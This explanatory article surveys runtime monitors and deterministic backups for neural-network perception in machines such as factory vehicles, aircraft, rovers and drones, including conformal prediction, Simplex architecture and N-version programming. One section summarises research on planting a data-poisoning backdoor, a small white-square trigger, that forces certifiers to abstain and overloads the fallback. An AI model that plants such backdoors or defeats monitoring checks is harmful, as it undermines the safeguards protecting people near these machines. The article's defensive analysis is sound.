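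Engineers can train several networks for the same task, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of doubt. This relies on the networks making different mistakes on inputs they were not trained for. But if they all learned from the same images of standing workers, they may agree on the wrong label for a crouching one.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs does not rely on the classifier's answer. One common type is the autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its training images. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so a large reconstruction error serves as a warning. This approach is based on the assumption that the classifier's mistakes occur on unfamiliar inputs and that such inputs produce large reconstruction errors. But the classifier might miss a worker whose shoulder is just visible behind a pallet, in an image of an aisle that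 is otherwise familiar and produces only a small reconstruction error.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes both ensembles and detectors as heuristics that correlate with perception faults but give no formal guarantee of correctness. It also cites a proof that, in a number of settings, no algorithm can reliably learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from examples.

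### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which produced the sets of estimates in the taxiway system described earlier, turns heuristics of this kind into an error-rate guarantee. For a classifier, each set consists of labels. Boursinos and Koutsoukos use a version with four steps.

1. Engineers set aside labelled calibration examples that play no part in training.
2. They choose a nonconformity score, which measures how odd an input looks when paired with a given label. One choice is the distance to the nearest training example with that label, divided by the distance to the nearest example with any other label. They compute this score for every calibration example, using its true label.
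3. For a new input $x$, the monitor tries each possible label $j$ and computes its score $\alpha(x,j)$. The p-value $p_j(x)$ is the fraction of calibration examples whose score is at least as high.
4. The monitor keeps every label whose p-value exceeds the chosen error rate $\varepsilon$.

The resulting set $\Gamma^\varepsilon(x)$ satisfies, up to a small correction for the size of the calibration set,

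$$P\big(y \notin \Gamma^\varepsilon(x)\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

The proof assumes that the new example and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. The new example's score, computed with its true label, is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the score falls among the highest 1% about 1% of the time, and the set omits the true label only in those cases. The proof makes no assumption about the network, so the guarantee still holds for a poor network, although the sets are larger.

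Boursinos and Koutsoukos show how $\varepsilon$ affects the set for an image of a 60 km/h speed-limit sign. When $\varepsilon$ is between 0.001 and 0.004, the set contains the signs for 50, 60 and 80 km/h. Between 0.004 and 0.006 it contains the signs for 50 and 60, and from 0.006 to about 0.012 it contains only the correct sign.

Their monitor accepts a prediction if the set contains exactly one label. If the set contains several, the monitor rejects the input and calls for a human. An empty set raises a different alarm, because it may mean the input is unlike the training data. To compute the distances quickly, they train a network that reduces each traffic-sign image to 128 numbers, placing signs of the same type close together and signs of different types far apart. The whole check takes less than a millisecond on a desktop computer with the simplest score, which compares the distances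 to the class centres.

They compared several versions on 43 types of German traffic sign. These are some of the results for $\varepsilon = 0.01$:

| Representation of the image | Nonconformity score | Errors | Several labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Class centres | 0.9% | 100% |
| Features from an ordinary classifier | Class centres | 0.9% | 71.8% |
| Features from an ordinary classifier | Nearest examples | 1.0% | 0% |
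| Features trained on pairs of images | Class centres | 1.2% | 8.7% |
| Features trained on triplets of images | Class centres | 1.5% | 22.6% |

The error rates are all fairly close to the 1% target, though two exceed it. The referral rates range from none of the images to all of them. A monitor that sends every image to the operator can meet the error target and still be useless. How well a version works also depends on the task. For the wall-following robot, the version that combined features trained on pairs of inputs with the class-centre score gave several labels for 46% of inputs at the same $\varepsilon$.

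The guarantee also covers all inputs together, so the error rate can be higher among the answers the monitor accepts. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1% and the monitor refers half the cases. If the referred sets all contain the true label, every error falls in the other half, and up to 2% of the accepted answers may be wrong. A bound on selective risk therefore requires dividing $\varepsilon$ by the coverage. The error rate can also be higher for rare classes. If one camera image in a hundred shows a person, a monitor could leave "person" out of the set every time it was the right label and still have an error rate of 1%. To limit such errors, the factory's owner would have to calibrate on images that show a person.

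Exchangeability often fails in cyber-physical systems. Successive video frames depend on one another, and Boursinos and Koutsoukos found in earlier work that conformal prediction performs worse on sequences. The weather also changes between calibration and use.

Sinha and colleagues deal with both difficulties in a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway. The network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. It is not a classifier, but the monitoring problem is the same. They trained it on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings. Its estimates deteriorate as soon as rain starts, and the aircraft leaves the runway in all 20 plotted runs without a monitor. Their monitor brakes the aircraft to a stop when the reconstruction error of an autoencoder gets too high.

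To set the alarm level, they take one score from each calibration run, recorded at the moment when the network's error first exceeds a stated limit. Separate runs are independent even though the frames within a run are not, so the ranking argument applies again. And because only runs with a fault count, the result limits the chance of missing a fault. That chance is at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + D,$$

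where $\delta$ is the tolerance that the engineers choose, $n$ is the number of recorded faults and $D$ measures how far conditions in use differ from those in calibration.

Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more drawn from the same mix of weather. The share of missed faults stayed below every bound they tried, and false alarms were close to zero even with a 5% bound. With a 10% bound, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure, and the other stops were unnecessary.

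These are good results, but the formula also shows their limits. A bound of 5% requires at least 20 recorded faults and a bound of 0.1% requires at least 1,000, all collected without hurting anybody. $D$ is zero if the conditions stay the same, but in general nobody can calculate it. The tests of monitors described here also date from 2019 to 2023, so they are a better guide to the weaknesses of each method than to the miss rate of a monitor built today.

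### Forcing the system onto its fallback

An attacker can also cause a system to hand over. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) study an attacker who wants the classifier to abstain as often as possible. Their monitor is a certifier, a program that tries to prove for each image that small changes to the image would not change its label. If the proof fails, the system abstains and uses its fallback.

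They describe the damage with two formulas. If the system abstains in a fraction $a$ of cases, its average utility is

$$u_{\text{total}} = (1-a)\,u_{\text{model}} + a\,u_{\text{fallback}}.$$

Suppose the factory vehicle delivers 40 loads an hour when the classifier is in charge and 5 an hour on its fallback. With 8% of cases referred it averages about 37 loads, and with 90% referred it averages 8.5. The second formula covers fallbacks that keep up the quality of the work but use more resources:

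$$c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}.$$

Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a human takes roughly a thousand times as long as a computer to classify an image. At 8 seconds per case, the factory's operator can handle at most 450 cases an hour. If a fleet produces 3,000 cases an hour, an 8% referral rate sends the operator 240 of them and a 90% rate sends 2,700.

Lorenz and colleagues raise $a$ with a backdoor, a hidden weakness that the attacker plants during training and later activates with a mark on the input. Their mark is a white square, four pixels wide, in the corner of the image. In one version of the attack, the attacker controls the training, as a dishonest supplier might. In the other, the attacker can only add to the training data, and adds marked images with random labels, equal in number to 1% of the original set. Because the labels are random, the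 network cannot learn a stable answer for marked images, and the proofs fail.

On handwritten digits, the share of marked images with a proof fell by up to 95 percentage points when the attacker controlled the training, and by about 85 when the attacker added 1% of bad data. On traffic signs, adding the bad data cut the share from 83% to 41% for a network trained specifically to make proofs easy. On unmarked images, accuracy barely changed and the share with a proof fell by at most 8 points, so a buyer who tested the network in the usual way would have little reason to suspect an attack.

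In one setting the attack failed to make the system abstain, but the outcome was arguably worse. For some of the digit networks trained for provable robustness, the proofs still held for about 94% of marked images. But networks trained this way labelled only about 9% of marked images correctly, averaged across all the settings tested. Most of the labels were wrong, but nothing triggered the fallback because the proofs were valid.

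Lorenz and colleagues then tried three existing defences against backdoors. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean data and retrains the rest. With three quarters of the neurons in one layer removed, the share of marked images with a proof rose from 16% to 38%, compared with 91% for clean images. Neural Cleanse looks for a small change that pushes every image towards one particular label, and trojan network detection looks for unusually strong activations. Neither found the backdoor, because this attack does not favour any label. Defences designed for this attack may do better. The experiments used fairly small networks because certifiers of that time scaled poorly, but on a larger network the attack still cut the share of traffic signs with a proof from 50% to 32%.

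Few factories would be attacked this way, but a dirty lens or new lamps could also raise the referral rate on every vehicle at once, and the two formulas apply whatever the cause. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, because tests on ordinary data misleadingly suggest that it will receive only an occasional difficult case. They also want a guaranteed limit on how often anyone can force the system to abstain. The factory's owner has no such limit, and should therefore check that all the vehicles can halt at once without blocking a fire exit.

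## What can a deterministic backup guarantee?

A monitor is useful only if control passes to the backup while the backup can still prevent the accident. If the factory vehicle starts braking when a person is half a metre away, it will hit them even though the monitor and the brakes both worked. If engineers can prove that the handover will always happen in time, they have a conditional guarantee, and the proof does not depend on how good the classifier is.

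### A simple controller behind a complex one

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues proposed in 1994 as a safe way to test new controllers on dangerous equipment. It has three parts.

- The complex controller runs the system in normal operation. It performs well, but nobody has verified it. In the factory, this is the camera classifier together with the controller that acts on its labels.
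- The simple controller does less, and engineers can verify it. In the factory, this is the circuit that cuts drive power and closes the brakes.
- The decision logic checks the state of the system many times a second, and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. In the factory, this is the scanner with its trip distance.

Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that diverse versions of a program make a system more robust, and proposed "using simplicity to control complexity". The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's own, explains the reasoning with a formula. If a component has complexity $C$ and a team has spent effort $E$ on it, the probability that it runs for a time $t$ without failing is

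$$R = e^{-kCt/E}.$$

Suppose a component built with the whole budget fails once in ten years on average, which gives it a 90% chance of surviving its first year. If the team splits the same budget equally among three versions that vote, each version fails three times as often, and the chance that at least two survive the year is 83%. If the team instead spends half the budget on the complex version and half on a backup that is a tenth as complex, the chance that at least one survives the year is 99.6%.

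The formula is a postulate chosen to reflect general experience with software, not derived from failure data. The last figure is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the two components fail independently and that the switch between them never fails. But the formula shows why the backup should be simple. The backup can be simple because it only has to meet the safety requirement. In the slides' example of power steering, a mechanical linkage lets the driver keep control when the power fails, although steering becomes harder.

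### The recoverable region

The decision logic relies on a recoverable region, which contains only states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet hit anything, but its state is outside the recoverable region because no driver or controller can prevent the crash.

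Write $x$ for the state of the system, which for the vehicle means its speed and its distance from the nearest person. If the system receives the command $u$, its state at the next check is $F(x,u)$. The simple controller's command is $b(x)$. A set of states $R$ supports the guarantee if three things are true:

1. No state in $R$ is an accident.
2. If $x$ is in $R$, then $F(x,b(x))$ is also in $R$, so the simple controller never leaves the region.
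3. The decision logic passes on the complex controller's command $u$ only if $F(x,u)$ is in $R$. Otherwise it sends $b(x)$.

If the system starts in $R$, its next state is also in $R$, whichever controller supplied the command, so the system is in $R$ at every later check. Engineers call a set with this property invariant. The vehicle must also stay safe between checks, so engineers either check often enough or add a margin for the distance it can travel between checks.

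The argument does not depend on the complex controller, which could send random commands without causing an accident. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, verification therefore gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and engineers do not need to repeat it when they change the controller. This is an advantage for the factory's owner, because a proof about the brakes still holds after someone retrains the classifier, even though retraining removes much of the value of the classifier's earlier test record.

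### Stopping for a person in the aisle

For the factory vehicle, engineers can write the region as a formula. Let the vehicle's speed be $v$, the delay between detection and braking $\tau$, and the deceleration $a$. A person walks towards the vehicle at speed $w$. The vehicle travels $v\tau$ during the delay and $v^2/2a$ while braking, and takes $\tau + v/a$ to stop. The state is recoverable if the distance to the person is at least

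$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + w\left(\tau + \frac{v}{a}\right).$$

At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², the vehicle needs 1.3 seconds and 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 metres to stop, slightly more than the rough figure of 1.5 metres given earlier. A person walking briskly towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 2.1 metres in that time, so the scanner must trip at about 3.7 metres. The original setting of 3 metres is more than enough for a person standing still, but the vehicle would still be moving at about 0.7 m/s when it met the walking person.

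| Conditions | Vehicle travels | Time to stop | Person walks | Scanner must trip at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, dry floor, 0.3 s delay | 1.6 m | 1.3 s | 2.1 m | 3.7 m |
| 2 m/s, dry floor, 0.5 s delay | 2.0 m | 1.5 s | 2.4 m | 4.4 m |
| 2 m/s, wet floor, 0.3 s delay | 2.6 m | 2.3 s | 3.7 m | 6.3 m |
| 1 m/s, dry floor, 0.3 s delay | 0.55 m | 0.8 s | 1.3 m | 1.8 m |

The wet floor in the table halves the braking to 1 m/s². If the owner sets the scanner to 3.7 metres and somebody then mops the aisle, the vehicle can still be moving at about 1.2 m/s when it hits a person walking towards it. With an extra 0.2 seconds of delay on a dry floor, it hits the person at about 0.7 m/s. In both cases the scanner, the circuit and the brakes all respond and the proof is correct, but the proof doesn't cover that floor or that delay.

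### What the proof assumes

The guarantee for the vehicle rests on five assumptions, and most guarantees of this kind need some version of each.

- The system knows its true state. A scanner whose beam sweeps the aisle at shin height passes under a load that sticks out from a shelf. If the distance came from the camera classifier instead, the proof would hold only while the classifier was right.
- Disturbances stay within a stated limit. The formula allows for a person walking at 1.6 m/s, but not for one who is running. It also does not allow for someone who steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead, because the vehicle is then outside the recoverable region before any check can take place.
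- The switch happens in time. The 0.3 seconds must cover the interval between two scans, the processing and the closing of the brakes, and it must be the longest delay that can occur, not the average.
- The actuators work as specified. Springs close the brakes even if the power fails, but worn linings brake more weakly.
- A safe state exists, and the backup can reach it. For the vehicle, this means standing still somewhere that is not a fire exit.

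Engineers can weaken some of these assumptions by adding a disturbance to $F$, such as a range of possible floor friction, and requiring the next state to stay in $R$ for every value in that range. This makes $R$ smaller, so the backup intervenes earlier. Real machines still deviate from their models, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a significant deviation invalidates the guarantee. The proof does not establish how likely such a deviation is.

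### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. Its best-known success is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

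Here the unverified complex controller was a human pilot. The instructor, as the human backstop, saw the danger and reacted quickly, but he could only act through the pilot, who was unconscious.

An F-16 has too many possible speeds, attitudes and surroundings to specify its recoverable region in advance. Auto GCAS therefore repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. It compares that path with stored terrain data plus a safety margin and takes over when the two meet. It always flies the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull, so engineers could verify it beforehand and pilots know what to expect.

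A system can check whether a state is recoverable by simulating the backup from that state. The state is recoverable if the simulated path avoids accidents and ends in a small region that engineers have already shown to be safe, such as the states in which a vehicle is stopped. This method works on more complicated machines than a formula does, and it adapts more easily when the surroundings change. However, small errors in the measurements or the model have more effect as the prediction gets longer.

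Keeping an escape path that has already been checked also relaxes the requirement that engineers verify the backup. The system can follow that path even if the backup later fails to find another one. Hobbs and colleagues note that a neural network can therefore propose the escape paths, as long as a trusted component checks each one before the system relies on it. The guarantee then depends on the checker and on the machine's ability to follow the path.

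Auto GCAS had three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Because of the first two, the system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. These exclusions are sensible, since a faulty navigation sensor could otherwise cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. But the guarantee does not cover those parts of a flight.

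Hobbs and colleagues also describe F3269, an ASTM standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, which manufacturers may use as a route to certification. It allows several recovery functions, such as avoiding the ground, avoiding other aircraft and keeping out of forbidden airspace. Engineers can verify each function separately, but two of them may require opposite manoeuvres. One experimental system deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, and may enter forbidden airspace while avoiding the ground. A single integrated function can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and forbidden airspace, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

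Some newer systems adjust the complex controller's command instead of replacing it. Let $h(x)$ be a function that is positive inside the recoverable region and zero on its boundary. At each moment, the system chooses the command closest to the one that the complex controller sent, provided that

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -k\,h(x).$$

This condition limits how fast the state can approach the boundary. On the boundary $h$ is zero, so the state cannot move further outwards. Ignoring the delay, $h = 2ad - v^2$ for the factory vehicle approaching a stationary object at distance $d$. With $k$ equal to 1 per second, the vehicle begins to slow down 3 metres from the object and never brakes harder than about 1 m/s². A Simplex switch would hold the vehicle at full speed until it was 1 metre away and then brake at 2 m/s². The gradual method puts less stress on the load, but it intervenes earlier and needs more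 computation.

### Handing control back

After a recovery, the complex controller usually has to take over again. If it does so as soon as the state re-enters the region, it may immediately repeat the command that triggered the recovery, and the two controllers can alternate rapidly. The factory vehicle would then lurch forward and brake several times a second.

Designers prevent this by setting stricter conditions for returning control to the complex controller than for switching to the backup. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. Other systems keep the backup in control for a fixed time, or until an operator has assessed the problem. The right choice depends on the reason for the switch. If a gust of wind pushed the system towards the boundary, the complex controller can probably resume once the system is steady. If the classifier has stopped recognising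 people because the camera lens is dirty, waiting does not help and someone has to clean the lens.

### A pendulum and a rover

A backup that runs on the same computer as a neural network may fail along with it. The network typically needs a large operating system and many third-party libraries, any of which can crash, respond late or let in an attacker. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) separates the network from the backup with a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network runs on one virtual machine, while the backup and the decision logic run on the other, which also controls the motors.

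Nesti and colleagues' first test used a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pole upright at its end. A small neural network did the balancing, and the backup was a simple linear controller. The state $x$ consists of two angles and their rates of change. They estimated the recoverable region as an ellipsoid, $x^T P x < 1$, where $P$ is a matrix fitted to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The backup takes over when $x^T P x$ reaches 1 and keeps control until that value falls below 0.1.

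When somebody pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards falling. The backup took over, steadied it and handed control back. This shows that the mechanism works, but the guarantee is weaker than the theory allows. The decision logic checks the pendulum's current state, not the state the next command will produce, so in principle one bad command could take the pole beyond recovery. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this and report that it never happened in extensive experiments. They also sampled the boundary of the ellipsoid while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the backup failed to recover. They say, however, that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

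The timing was also tight. In 10,000 measurements, the longest time for a state to reach the network and a command to come back was 3.976 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control period. The decision logic also checks for late responses by monitoring whether the network's commands are fresh.

The second test resembles the factory. A neural network steered a rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s along a corridor 20 metres long and about two metres wide, with two turns. The backup used only a lidar, which measured distances with laser beams ten times a second. It reduced the readings to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees on each side. As an obstacle got closer, the backup limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover. A human operator then had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

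Nesti and colleagues drove the rover at a wall near its top speed, and the backup stopped it before impact. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the backup triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. A quick trigger won't prevent a collision if the box lands too close, as with the worker who steps out from behind a rack. In a simulated attack, they doubled the speeds the network commanded. The backup reduced the speeds near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a collision.

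These results are encouraging, but they are not a proof. The stopping distances came from experiments because the floor was slippery and the rover skidded. The backup's side margins also depend partly on the network. Nesti and colleagues kept them small because cautious margins would have caused many needless stops in a narrow corridor. They considered small margins acceptable because the network's output cannot normally exceed 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. One successful run at 2 m/s does not show that the side margins are wide enough at that speed.

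The backup was not very simple either. On the pendulum, it ran on a small real-time operating system and one processor core. On the rover, it needed a stripped-down version of Linux, two cores and a widely used robotics package that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Isolation protects the backup from the neural network's software, but not from faults in the backup's own software. Three of the seven researchers also have a financial interest in the company that makes the hypervisor, so independent tests would be useful.

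### Planning for the loss of perception

The rover's lidar keeps working when the neural network fails, but many machines have no second sensor that can do the same job. A delivery drone that locates obstacles only by camera cannot steer around them once perception fails, and even landing may be dangerous if there is a road below.

Sinha and colleagues address this with fallback-safe model predictive control. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command, and then plans again. Their version makes two plans at every step. The normal plan uses the camera and pursues the drone's task. The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain reliable without the camera, such as speed and orientation. It must end in a recovery set, a set of states in which the drone can stay safe without perception, such as having landed in an open field.

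Both plans must begin with the same command. If the monitor raises an alarm after the drone has carried out that command, the drone has already completed the first step of the fallback plan and can continue with it. To make sure the fallback plan is valid, the planner calculates every state the drone could reach given the wind and normal perception errors, and requires all of them to be safe.

Sinha and colleagues simulated a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions and drifts in the wind. In one simulation, the drone's camera failed while the drone was using it to land. With a conventional planner, which assumed that perception would keep working, the drone crashed. With the fallback-safe planner, it climbed away into open air. In another simulation, the drone had to cross a road without landing on it. When the planner looked for a fallback only after the camera failed, the drone came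 down on the road. The fallback-safe planner slowed the drone before the road and let it cross only after finding a way to reach the far side without the camera.

These drone simulations assumed a perfect monitor, so they test only the planning. For the aircraft, Sinha and colleagues combined the planner with the calibrated monitor described earlier. The planner's guarantee holds as long as the monitor detects the fault in time, so the chance that the aircraft leaves its limits during a run is no higher than the monitor's bound on missed faults.

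A Simplex backup is designed for the possibility that the complex controller will take the worst possible action at any moment. Sinha and colleagues instead rely on learned perception until the monitor raises an alarm. This lets them use information that no other sensor provides, but their guarantee is only as good as the monitor's calibration. Their system also cannot return to normal operation after a fault, so a drone that lands because of a brief glare on the lens stays grounded until someone intervenes.

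### Machines that cannot simply stop

For a machine that can't stop in place, engineers look for a motion it can repeat safely. An aeroplane, for example, can circle in airspace known to be clear. That gives a small recoverable set, and the system only has to check that the aeroplane can always reach the circle. The aeroplane will eventually run out of fuel, so circling only gives a pilot or another system time to find somewhere to land.

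A spacecraft's backup can sometimes keep it safe without running the engines continuously. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 50-kilogram craft that must stay at least half a kilometre from another one in orbit. In a standard model of their motion, certain combinations of position and speed put the craft on a closed ellipse around its neighbour, which it follows without using fuel. The backup steers the craft onto an ellipse wide enough to keep the required distance. In a 40-minute simulation, the complex controller steered the craft towards a point where it could rest relative to its neighbour, and the decision logic switched to the backup whenever the next command would have left the craft unable to reach any such ellipse safely. In practice, a small disturbance can push the craft off its ellipse, so it still needs a controller to correct its course from time to time.

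In automated driving, a fallback aims to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stable stop in a place that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot continue its trip. Some risk remains, and how much depends on the place. A car stopped on the hard shoulder is safer than one stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, but a car in the middle lane has to change lanes to reach the shoulder, which requires some of the perception that may have just failed. Even a short move can do harm, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023 while pulling over after a collision.

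A car's designers need to prove that it can always brake to a halt. They also need to show that the places where it might halt are acceptable, or restrict it to roads where they are. A taxiing aircraft poses the same problem, since stopping on a runway is safe only while no other aircraft is about to land there.

### The price of caution

Every backup that acts early enough to be safe will sometimes act unnecessarily. To find out how early Auto GCAS could act without annoying pilots, its designers ran a study in 1995 in which pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could prevent a crash. The system therefore has a window of 1.5 seconds in which to act.

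One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The F-16 has an off switch for it, as well as a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch made pilots trust the system more. But the system guarantees nothing while it is off, so its false alarm rate affects safety as well as convenience. Lift doors, by contrast, can reopen needlessly many times without much harm, because people can take the stairs.

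The factory's owner could keep the guarantee on a wet floor by setting the scanner to 6.3 metres all year. Suppose this increases needless stops from 3 an hour to 12, and each one wastes a minute. A vehicle that delivers 40 loads an hour would then deliver about 6 fewer, even when the floor is dry.

Slowing down in stages, as the rover does, would disrupt the vehicle's work less. On a dry floor, the vehicle would slow to 1 m/s when a person is about 4.5 metres away and stop only at 1.8 metres, so it would not stop for people who cross the aisle further ahead. When the floor is wet, the owner could limit the speed to 1 m/s from the start. The vehicle would then need only 2.9 metres, which is within the scanner's setting of 3.7 metres, but somebody would have to remember to change the limit before the cleaners arrive.

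## How much safer does a backup make the whole system?

Suppose the factory vehicle's camera channel fails on one demand in 1,000, and so does its scanner channel. Multiplying the two figures gives the vehicle's failure rate only if the channels fail independently, so that a failure of the camera channel makes a failure of the scanner channel no more likely. In that case, the vehicle fails on one demand in a million, which at fifty demands a day is once in 55 years. If both channels always fail on the same demands, the vehicle fails on one demand in 1,000, as it would without the scanner.

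Multiplying failure probabilities works better for hardware that wears out than for software. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) write in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that engineers generally accept such hardware failures as independent, but that this does not follow for software. Software fails because of design mistakes, and an exact copy contains the same mistakes. Engineers therefore have to build a different second channel and hope that its mistakes are different too.

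### Why separately built channels fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority output. The idea dates from 1978. N versions cost about N times as much as one, so interest stayed mostly within safety-critical engineering. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions much cheaper and that people have started experimenting with them.

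*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

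Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

The benefit of a backup depended heavily on which two programs were paired. Versions 8, 20 and 24 had all passed their acceptance tests. Version 8 failed on 323 of the million cases, and version 20, from the other university, failed on all 323 as well. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Version 24 failed on 260 cases, but version 8 handled all of those correctly. In a system that either program could keep safe, pairing version 8 with version 24 would have covered all million cases, while adding version 20 as a backup for version 8 would have prevented none of its failures.

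Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. The programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one of their programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the other did.

The experiment used small programs, none longer than 1,004 lines, and a single problem. Most of the students had little professional experience, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming objected, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. But the finding has held up. Eckhardt and colleagues studied 20 versions of an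 aerospace program, written by 60 programmers at four universities, and also found no grounds for assuming that versions fail independently. According to a model by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), minor changes in how the teams work would probably not help much.

The usual explanation is that some demands are harder than others. Suppose two separately built channels both have the miss rates used earlier, 1 in 2,000 for people who are standing and 1 in 50 for the 2.5% who are crouching, so that each has a pfd of about 0.001. Suppose also that for any given posture the channels fail independently. They both miss a crouching person 1 time in 2,500, and the share of all demands on which both fail is

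$$0.975 \times 0.0005^2 + 0.025 \times 0.02^2 \approx 0.00001.$$

This is ten times the product of the two pfds, even though neither channel affects the other. When one channel fails, the person is probably crouching, and the other channel is then more likely to fail as well. In general, as Littlewood and Rushby explain,

$$\text{pfd of the system} = \text{pfd}_A \times \text{pfd}_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B),$$

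where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the channels' chances of failure on each kind of demand. The covariance is positive if both channels tend to find the same demands hard. It can be negative if they find different ones hard, which is a good reason to pair a camera with a laser scanner. But usually nobody knows its value, and two pfds do not reveal it.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when failure rates are very low, for much the same reason that they cannot establish the failure rate itself. Some engineers still multiply the two probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) because they have deliberately overstated both. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*,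 reject this argument because nobody can tell whether the overstatement is large enough to make up for the dependence between failures.

### A channel that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance when one channel is very simple. Their approach came from one author's work in the early 1990s on Sizewell B, the nuclear plant described earlier, whose primary protection system had to achieve a pfd no higher than 0.001. That system was complex partly because it also tested and managed its own redundant hardware.

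The hard-wired secondary system was simple enough that engineers might reasonably have claimed it had no design faults. A regulator might accept that this claim is, say, 99% likely to be true, but should not accept it as certain. Littlewood and Rushby worked out how to combine such a claim with the primary system's probability of failure on demand (pfd).

They call a channel perfect if it would never fail to do its safety job, however long it ran. Perfect differs from correct, which means meeting a written specification. A correct program can still fail if the specification is wrong. A program can also be perfect but break a minor requirement that has nothing to do with safety. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state. There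 are four cases, depending on whether A fails on the demand and whether B is perfect.

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | System is safe | System is safe |
| A fails | System is safe | System may fail |

Only one case can lead to a system failure, which gives

$$P(\text{system fails}) = P(\text{system fails} \mid A \text{ fails}, B \text{ imperfect}) \times P(A \text{ fails}, B \text{ imperfect}).$$

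Nobody knows the first factor, so Littlewood and Rushby replace it with 1, its largest possible value. They assume, in other words, that if B has any fault, it fails every time A does. This leaves

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(A \text{ fails} \mid B \text{ imperfect}) \times P(B \text{ imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B.$$

The last step works because whether B has a fault is independent of whether A fails on this particular demand. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with two urns. One contains every demand the system could meet, and the black balls are demands on which A fails. The other contains every program B's developers could have produced, and the black balls are programs with a fault. The draw from one urn does not affect the draw from the other, so the probabilities can be multiplied. With two pfds there would be only one urn, because both channels face the same demand, and a hard demand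 makes both more likely to fail.

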